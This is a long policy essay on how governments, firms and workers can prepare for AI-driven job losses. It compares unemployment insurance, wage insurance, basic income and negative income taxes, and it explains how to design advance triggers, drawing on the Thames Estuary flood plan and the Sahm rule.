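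Trade Adjustment Assistance shows how aid for one kind of job loss can go wrong. Officials first had to certify that imports had caused the layoffs. In 2012 the consultancy Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed people outside the programme, and found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year after losing their jobs. That wasn't a randomised trial, and a later study by Benjamin Hyman, which compared applicants assigned to stricter and more lenient officials, found cumulative gains of around $50,000 over ten years. Certifying harm from AI would be harder, since officials would have to decide why a firm hadn't filled a vacancy.

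**A basic income now** would reach everyone, including people every other measure misses. At $1,000 a month for 260 million adults, it would cost $3.1 trillion a year, about a tenth of a $30 trillion economy. The research group OpenResearch paid 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 were about two percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work, and they worked a little over an hour less a week.

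Cash-payment pilots can't tell us much about an upheaval. The Bay Area schemes described in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) paid about $1,300 a month for a year, in a region where most adults had work. If jobs disappeared quickly across the economy, there would be too few for the people who wanted them, so it would matter much less if the payments made people slightly less willing to work. An upheaval would also add a new argument for the payments. Mureithi's *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026) reports the writer Martin Ford's argument that if wages no longer give people money to spend, the economy will need another way to provide it.

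The details would need revising too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a fixed payment would quickly become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. If output grew by 10% a year, as in Amodei's 2025 scenario, it would double in about seven years, and $1,000 a month would be worth half as much relative to average income.

None of the six is mainly a way to stop firms from automating. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm replaces too many workers because it ignores the sales that all firms lose when people have less to spend. In the model, a basic income doesn't change how much firms automate, retraining partly corrects the excess, and a tax on automation corrects it fully. This is a reason to consider such a tax only if one accepts the model, and setting the right rate would require a good estimate of the lost spending.

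### General insurance or help designed for AI

Unemployment insurance does better in the table than more specialised aid, and *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument, also favours it. The article argues that nobody knows which workers AI will affect, so the government should strengthen a programme that already covers most occupations in all 50 states. If Congress had believed Hinton's forecast and subsidised new careers for radiologists, the money would have gone to people in a booming profession. Congress might also design a programme for new graduates and then find that mid-career workers needed it more.

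History gives the essay some support. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that when telephone companies automated their exchanges, young women entering the job market found other kinds of work, while the operators who lost their jobs suffered. Unemployment insurance is well suited to people like those operators, since it wouldn't have needed a special law for telephone exchanges or an official to decide what had caused each layoff.

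But the essay assumes that displaced workers will eventually find other work. One reader objected that they wouldn't if AI could do every job for less than it costs to feed and house a person. Benefits that last about half a year and require people to keep applying for jobs make little sense when there are no jobs. The government could remove the time limit and the job-search rule, but then a person's income would depend permanently on how their last job had ended. Someone who had resigned to try contract work, or who had graduated too late to get a first job, would receive nothing. If the government also stopped considering how people had lost their jobs, or whether they had ever had one, unemployment insurance would become a basic income.

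The 121 futures support the same conclusion, since unemployment insurance passed in all of them only when it had no time limit and also paid people who had never worked. This is a strong objection to relying on unemployment insurance alone, but a much weaker argument for a basic income today, because a government can widen the insurance rules later if work doesn't return.

The insurance could also fail to cover an upheaval that doesn't eliminate all jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% as much as a person, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, and layoffs accounted for more of the lost jobs than reduced hiring did. When AI cost the same as a person, nobody was laid off, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points because firms gave vacancies to AI and people who were already looking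 couldn't find work. The simulation doesn't predict the size of the effect in a real economy, but it shows that unemployment could more than double without any layoffs.

Pay may also fall before employment does. Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects AI's impact to appear in wages first. Wage insurance normally requires a change of employer, so it also wouldn't help someone who keeps the same job at lower pay.

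Building payment systems is easier to justify than setting rules about who qualifies, because every kind of benefit needs a way to pay people. Governments can also build these systems outside unemployment offices. Within about three weeks of the 2020 pandemic law, the federal tax agency had sent more than 80 million one-off payments, many of them to people with no claim to unemployment insurance.

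*Economic Policy for AGI*, from Google DeepMind's institute (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), evaluates a wider set of eleven policies. It considers separately how each would affect people's welfare and power over their own lives, how feasible it is, and how durable it would be across scenarios. This separation is sensible because a policy can be durable but politically impossible, as a basic income probably is for now. A research paper with the same title, from the same company, assesses 24 measures in conditions that range from a mild shock to an economy with almost no human work. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax.

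A negative income tax pays people whose income is low and reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose it guarantees $12,000 a year and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. A graduate with no job gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and someone who earns $24,000 gets nothing. The payments grow automatically when incomes fall, whether because firms lay people off, stop hiring or cut pay. Its usefulness therefore depends less on the form the harm takes than that of any other measure in the table except a basic income, and it costs much less than a basic income when most people have work.

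A negative income tax would still pay nothing to a paralegal whose pay falls from $70,000 to $40,000, while wage insurance covering half the loss would pay her $15,000 a year for as long as it lasted. Randomised trials of negative income taxes in the United States between 1968 and 1982 also found that husbands worked about two weeks less a year and that wives reduced their work by more. The paper's assessments come from an automated method that uses several AI agents, so they are better treated as organised judgements than as evidence about what the policies would do.

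Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* divides policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts, and warns against treating them as competing solutions to the same problem. Some policies replace income for a few months, some redistribute wealth over decades, and others discourage automation. A government could reasonably want wage insurance, better payment systems and a draft law for a negative income tax at the same time.

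### Is anything really "no regret"?

People often call measures like these "no regret", normally meaning that they would be worth their cost even if the upheaval never came. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* takes this view, saying that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for not helping workers today. Hardly any measure is literally "no regret", because in a future with little change the cheapest choice is usually to do nothing.

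In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, doubt that government aid would help workers through the transition. They say earlier attempts to cushion such transitions did little for the people making them and raised the cost for everybody else. In their view, the gains from technology come from workers and capital moving quickly to better uses, and a safety net slows this down.

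If they are right, a measure can be cheap, popular and suited to every future, and still waste money in all of them. The training trials give them some support. So does Mathematica's evaluation of the trade programme, and a training scheme that raises nobody's earnings in ordinary years can hardly be "no regret". Their warning that safety nets could idle millions of workers isn't absurd for a basic income either. If the two-point fall in OpenResearch's trial held for 200 million people of working age, it would mean 4 million fewer people working or looking for work. (That is a rough guide at best, since the participants were young and had low incomes.)

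Wage insurance is much harder to fit into their argument, because it pays only people who have taken a new job, and those people got back to work sooner. If the goal is to move workers quickly to better uses, as Solon and Gramm argue, wage insurance does well and long-lasting short-time work does badly. Unemployment insurance is in between. Benefits can lengthen a job search, but a laid-off accountant who can pay the rent for six months may also find a job that uses her skills instead of taking the first one available.

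So each measure needs its own evidence from ordinary years before the label applies. Better labour statistics and wage insurance for older workers probably qualify. Modernised benefit systems qualify if the modernisation projects succeed, but some earlier projects failed. General retraining and a basic income don't qualify on present evidence, though either could still be worth having in some futures.

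### What a firm can do

A firm can test its staffing plans in the same way. Suppose an accounting firm normally hires 40 graduates a year and is considering hiring none for the next three years. Each trainee costs $50,000 more than their work is worth, so the firm would save $6 million on 120 trainees. But half of them would have stayed and become experienced staff. If the firm still needs 60 such people later, hiring them from rivals might cost $200,000 each, or $12 million in total.

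| Graduates hired each year | Regret if AI also replaces experienced staff | Regret if the firm still needs them |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6 million |
| 20 | $3 million | $3 million |
| 40 | $6 million | $0 |

Hiring 20 has the smallest maximum regret. All three choices have the same average regret, $3 million, if the two outcomes are equally likely, so hiring 20 isn't cheaper on average. A firm with good reason to think one outcome likelier should favour the choice that suits it. But if rivals have also stopped hiring graduates, the firms will all be bidding for the same few experienced accountants, and the price will be well above $200,000. This favours hiring at least some graduates, as does keeping people who know how to train them.

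A firm can easily overlook the possibility that AI investment collapses. Its AI supplier might then raise prices sharply or close, and a firm that had dismissed everyone who understood the work would be in trouble. Short software contracts and written procedures are cheap protection, as is moving staff to other work before considering layoffs. Amodei suggests that governments offer firms incentives to reassign staff in this way.

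### What one worker can do

A single worker can't average good and bad outcomes over many careers, so avoiding ruin matters more to her than to a government. Savings help in all five futures. Suppose a paralegal spends $4,000 a month and would receive $2,000 a month in unemployment benefits. She needs $12,000 to get through the 26 weeks for which benefits usually last, and another $12,000 for the three months after that. Keeping these savings in AI shares would be risky, because the shares might rise sharply in a fast general loss but would fall in an investment collapse, just as employers were cutting jobs.

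Learning to use AI tools well in her own field takes little time or money and is probably useful in most of the futures. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* argues against retraining displaced workers as software engineers, because knowledge of a field is scarce and skill with AI tools is comparatively easy to learn. It gives the example of a former paralegal whose knowledge of contract law is valuable because she can spot a clause that an AI system has invented. That advantage would shrink if AI stopped making such mistakes, so it justifies learning the tools now but is a poor reason to assume the job is safe.

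Expensive and irreversible steps need much stronger evidence. Before borrowing $60,000 for a new degree, she could ask which employers hired last year's graduates and at what salary, because the training programmes with the best results were tied to particular employers. She could also take a short course while still working to find out whether she likes the new field, and she would lose little if the upheaval never came.

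When entry-level jobs are scarce, a new graduate often has to choose between waiting for the right job and taking a worse one. The Canadians who graduated in recessions recovered partly by moving to better employers over the following years. That suggests taking the worse job and continuing to apply, although this worked for them because the better jobs came back.

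## Deciding in advance what evidence will start action

A graduate who takes a worse job and keeps applying for better ones has to decide at some point whether the better ones are coming back. She could plan now to take a three-month course run with a local employer if 40 applications over six months bring fewer than two interviews, and to drop that plan if she gets an offer in her own field.

Her rule is a trigger, an observable threshold, fixed in advance, that starts an agreed action. A complete trigger has four parts:

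- **an indicator**, which is what she watches (interviews per application)
- **a threshold** (fewer than two in 40)
- **an agreed action** (the course)
- **a rule for stopping** (an offer in her own field)

Public policies often lack some of these parts. In 1976 Russell Alexander asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the swine flu vaccine instead of using it, and nobody gave him a threshold. Basharzad's rule of waiting for clear evidence of widespread harm has no indicator or number, so he and a signatory of the July statement could read the same jobs report and disagree about whether it met his condition.

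### A flood plan with decision dates

Flood planners have developed this idea in the most detail. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that starts from the available actions instead of a forecast. For each action, planners work out the conditions in which it would stop being good enough, such as the sea level at which a wall would be too low. The sea may reach that level in 2060 or 2090, but planners don't have to agree on the date to know what they would do next.

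Planners draw the possible actions like a metro map, with a line for each and stations where they can change lines. In one example, the current policy starts to fail after four years. One replacement would last only about five more years, two would last the whole century, and a fourth would last the century in every scenario but one. Planners can choose the fourth if they accept that they may have to switch later. They then monitor the relevant conditions and set triggers for the next action.

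London has a plan of this type. *Thames Estuary 2100* (Environment Agency, 2016) is designed to protect 1.25 million people and £200 billion of property from tidal floods. The planners assumed the sea would rise 90 cm by 2100 but can adapt the plan to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. They chose ten indicators to monitor, and the agency reviews the evidence every five years and updates the plan every ten.

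The first full update changed two of the main dates, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) show:

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Thames Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what will eventually replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |

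The sea was rising about as fast as the planners had expected, so they still expect to replace the barrier in 2070. But the agency had to close the barrier more often, which was a reason to raise the upstream walls sooner. Planners who watched only the sea level would have missed this. For jobs, the equivalent would be to watch both how many people are unemployed and how quickly unemployment offices pay them.

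### Two American triggers

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government should send money to households automatically when a recession starts. Payments would begin when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months reached half a percentage point above the lowest three-month average of the previous year. In past data, this rule would have triggered payments early in every recession since 1970 and hardly ever at any other time.

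The Sahm rule signaled a recession again in the summer of 2024, when unemployment reached 4.3%, but no recession followed. Sahm had warned that this might be a false alarm, because part of the rise came from more people looking for work, many of them immigrants. Congress had never adopted her rule as a trigger for spending, so the false alarm cost the government nothing.

The Extended Benefits programme is a trigger that Congress did pass, in 1970. It adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment benefits in a state where unemployment is high. Under the basic trigger, the share of insured workers drawing regular benefits must be at least 5%, and at least 120% of its average at the same time of year in the previous two years. Suppose that share doubles from 3% to 6% and stays there:

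| Year | Share drawing benefits | Average of the two years before | Ratio | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 100% | No |
| 2 | 6% | 3% | 200% | Yes |
| 3 | 6% | 4.5% | 133% | Yes |
| 4 | 6% | 6% | 100% | No |

In year 4 the state loses the extra weeks of benefits although nothing has improved. This is a serious flaw if the jobs never come back, because the programme would treat lasting unemployment as normal. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress temporarily allowed states to look back three years instead of two. The indicator also excludes graduates who never had a job and people whose regular benefits have run out.

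States can add a second trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, but many haven't, which is one reason the programme works unevenly. Congress has passed temporary extensions on top of it seven times since 1970, most recently in 2020.

### Triggers for AI

Anthropic groups its proposals into three tiers by unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that move staff to new roles |
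| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments to people who have used theirs up or can't find a first job, limits on the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Benefits that converge on a common minimum, and perhaps new taxes and universal payments |

Anthropic prefers the unemployment rate because people understand it and statisticians publish it regularly. It also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, the share of people in the labour force, and the share of national income that goes to workers, but it sets no thresholds for these. It expects to phase out some of the earlier measures if unemployment approaches the third tier, because those measures tie people's income to having a job, but it gives no figure for when this would begin.

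The first tier isn't really a trigger, because it covers what governments should do now. The second may come too late. On the rough numbers used earlier, losing 10 million entry-level jobs would raise American unemployment to about 10%, so a government that waited for 10% would act only after the forecast job losses had happened.

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill with a lower threshold, under which benefits could last 52 weeks instead of up to 26 once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes the bill as one of a series, many of which would create training programmes. National unemployment has reached 8.5% in four periods since 1948.

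The next table shows when each threshold would be crossed if 10 million jobs disappeared at a steady rate, starting from 4.0% unemployment. It assumes that nobody who loses a job finds another or stops looking.

| Time taken to lose 10 million jobs | Sahm's rule fires | Unemployment reaches 8.5% | Unemployment reaches about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Month 4 | Month 19 | Month 24 |
| About 3½ years (by May 2030) | Month 5 | Month 32 | Month 42 |
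| 15 years | Never | Year 12 | Year 15 |

Sahm's rule is much faster in the first two cases. In the third, unemployment rises by only 0.4 points in any twelve months, so the rule never fires. A government worried about both fast and slow losses could use both kinds of threshold and act when either is met.

Sarma and colleagues suggest different policies should respond to different evidence. Safety measures should follow what AI has been shown to do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Policies for workers can follow observed effects, such as lost jobs and lower wages. But they warn that waiting for those effects assumes disruption takes years. If AI quickly took over a wide range of office work, people could lose their jobs faster than they could retrain or new industries could hire them. Improving unemployment insurance and expanding training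 take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments have to start before the losses appear.

They also distrust automatic "trip wires" for AI capabilities. AI systems have passed professional exams and other milestones without much change in policy, partly because people disagree about what each milestone means. They would rather use such thresholds to prompt a reassessment, for example if AI automated more than half of AI research. Their caution applies less to automatic triggers for unemployment benefits, since there is little dispute about whether unemployment has reached 8.5%.

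### Real and false alarms

A low threshold gives earlier warning but also more false alarms. Suppose an upheaval has a 5% chance of starting in any period, and an indicator fires in 90% of periods with an upheaval and 10% of quiet ones. Out of 1,000 periods, the indicator catches 45 of the 50 upheavals but also fires in 95 of the 950 quiet periods. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, are real.

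Under the invented costs used to explain the value of waiting, committing to the full $100 billion response is the cheapest choice only if the chance of an upheaval is above 60%, so an alarm that is right a third of the time doesn't justify it. If every alarm started the full response, false alarms would cost an average of $9.5 billion per period. If each alarm started only $2 billion of steps, false alarms would cost an average of $190 million. Those steps could include hiring temporary claims staff, surveying firms every month instead of every quarter, and updating the draft bill for emergency income support. The government can reverse all of them, and none is likely to scare students away from a profession.

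Now suppose a stricter threshold catches only 60% of upheavals but gives a false alarm in just 1% of quiet periods. It produces 30 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so three-quarters are real, which is enough to justify the full response. But it misses 20 of the 50 upheavals. So it makes sense to take the cheap steps at a low threshold and the expensive ones at a high threshold.

Two thresholds would also help the two analysts who put the chance of an upheaval at 2% and 40% respectively. After an alarm at the low threshold, they should raise their estimates to 16% and 86%. After an alarm at the high one, they should raise them to 55% and 98%, which brings the sceptic close to the 60% that justifies the full response.

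Statisticians can estimate how often an indicator gives false alarms by running it on decades of past data. They can't check the 90% detection rate this way, because there has never been an AI upheaval.

### How soon the numbers arrive

A trigger can't fire before somebody publishes the data. In the United States, some data arrive quickly and some don't:

| Data | Usual delay | What they can miss |
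|---|---|---|
| New claims for unemployment benefits | Five days after the week ends | People who never had a job |
| Unemployment rate | About a week after the month ends | People who have stopped looking, and pay cuts |
| Job openings and hires | About five weeks after the month ends | Which occupations are hiring |
| Job counts from employers' insurance records | About five months after the quarter ends | Very little, but they come late |

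Early figures can also be wrong. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employers had added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March than it had first reported. In October a government shutdown stopped the household survey, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. A law that includes a trigger needs to specify what happens when a number is missing.

The unemployment rate is also a poor guide to an upheaval that starts with cancelled vacancies. Layoffs are a poor guide for the same reason, yet Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would expand support automatically when they spike. The unemployment rate can also fall because people have left the labour force, as it did over the past year. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would be a useful second indicator because it falls when people give up looking and retirement hardly affects it. For a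 squeeze on entry-level jobs, a government could track the share of recent graduates in work.

New data sources could fill some of the gaps. Brynjolfsson's dashboard uses payroll records, and Anthropic publishes an index of how people use Claude in different occupations. Anthropic concedes that one company's data is incomplete, and proposes a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy and report the signals that should start a response. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI.

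Asking employers why they laid people off may not produce much evidence. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its layoff notices for firms to tick if automation was a reason, and hardly any ticked it in the first few months. A firm has little to gain from ticking the box, and its managers may not know the answer.

### Whether AI has to be the cause

Some proposals would help only people who lose their jobs to AI or other technology. Wyden's bill would give workers displaced by technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" with longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI.

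The economist Robert Litan (2026) calls his proposal affordable in its title, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. The cost of transition insurance depends mostly on how many people claim it. If each claim paid a hypothetical $500 a week for 26 weeks, or $13,000 in total, 100,000 claims would cost $1.3 billion and 10 million would cost $130 billion.

Someone has to decide who qualifies, and it would be harder to show that AI caused a layoff than it was to show that imports did under Trade Adjustment Assistance. Economists can sometimes identify AI's effect, but with a delay. Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot came out in 2026 with data that ended in June 2025. If job losses from automation are concentrated in the first year of recessions, as research cited by AI Frontiers suggests, AI's effect would be hardest to separate from the recession's when the trigger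 mattered most.

The cause of a job loss makes little difference to whether someone needs income support, because a laid-off accountant has to pay the rent whether she lost her job to AI or to high interest rates. The Argument makes this case for general unemployment insurance, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for protecting people who lose a job "for any reason". A trigger that ignored the cause would still send help to people who needed it if unemployment rose for a reason other than AI.

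The cause of job losses matters much more for taxes and restrictions on AI. Casar's *Tax AI, Create Jobs* proposes an AI tax whose rate would adjust to keep unemployment from rising. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes passing a tax on corporate equity now and leaving it dormant until an index of job disruption triggers it. If a banking crisis raised unemployment, Casar's tax could go up even though AI hadn't caused the job losses, and firms would pay more during a recession. The limits on displacement that Anthropic supports at around 10% unemployment have the same problem, since the United States reached that level in 1982 and 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. Triggers for these policies need a second condition, such as larger job losses in the occupations and firms that use AI most.

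### Whether governments keep the promise

A legislature can pass a trigger and later cancel it. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would cut the fees Medicare pays doctors if spending grew too fast. It postponed the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014, then repealed the formula in 2015. Social Security payments have risen automatically with prices since 1975. Triggers that increase payments seem to last longer than triggers that take something away, so a trigger for longer unemployment benefits would probably take effect on time, but a trigger for limits on AI adoption might not.

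Benefits can also end too early. In the summer of 2021, about half of US states stopped paying the extra federal unemployment benefits before the programmes expired. A numerical stopping rule, such as six consecutive months with employment back at its earlier level, would at least make an early exit obvious.

Flood planners have had similar trouble. In *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) examined 238 papers and found that only 13 defined values that would trigger action. Governments have fully carried out few of the plans, partly because politicians think in short cycles and developers want quick profits. American courts have rejected some adaptive water plans because agencies hadn't specified how they would meet their legal duties. The Dutch flood programme has done better, with legal backing, long-term funding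 and an evaluation every six years.

Wyden's bill is unlikely to pass, as Blake notes, because Democrats are in the minority in the Senate. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Is a trigger just a delay?

Critics of the London plan say it puts off the hard decision. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* quotes one critic, Cloke, who complains of a "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that the barrier took 31 years to build after the 1953 flood. The Environment Agency replies that deciding by 2040 leaves time to have a new or upgraded barrier working by 2070. That allows 30 years, while the original decision deadline of 2050 would have left only 20.

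Most of the 31 years were spent deciding. Parliament didn't authorise the barrier until 1972, and it was in use ten years later. A trigger with an agreed action is meant to shorten the deciding stage. Ahead of 2040, the Environment Agency is also maintaining the existing defences and protecting the land that future ones will need, according to its *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme*.

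A trigger for responding to job losses can still delay help if its threshold is too high. Suppose 10 million jobs disappear over two years and the government wants help to arrive by month 12, when half of them have gone. If the data take a month and the response takes four, unemployment must reach the threshold by month 7, so the threshold can be no higher than about 5.7%. Unemployment would also reach that level in ordinary recessions, but this is a small drawback for unemployment benefits, which people need in recessions anyway.

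If the response takes ten months because the payment systems are old, help will arrive in time only if the threshold is about 4.2%, the unemployment rate in month 1. That is below the November 2025 rate of 4.5%, so the trigger would fire in ordinary times. No threshold works well until the government shortens the response. With a threshold of 8.5% and a four-month response, help would arrive in month 24, when all 10 million jobs had gone.
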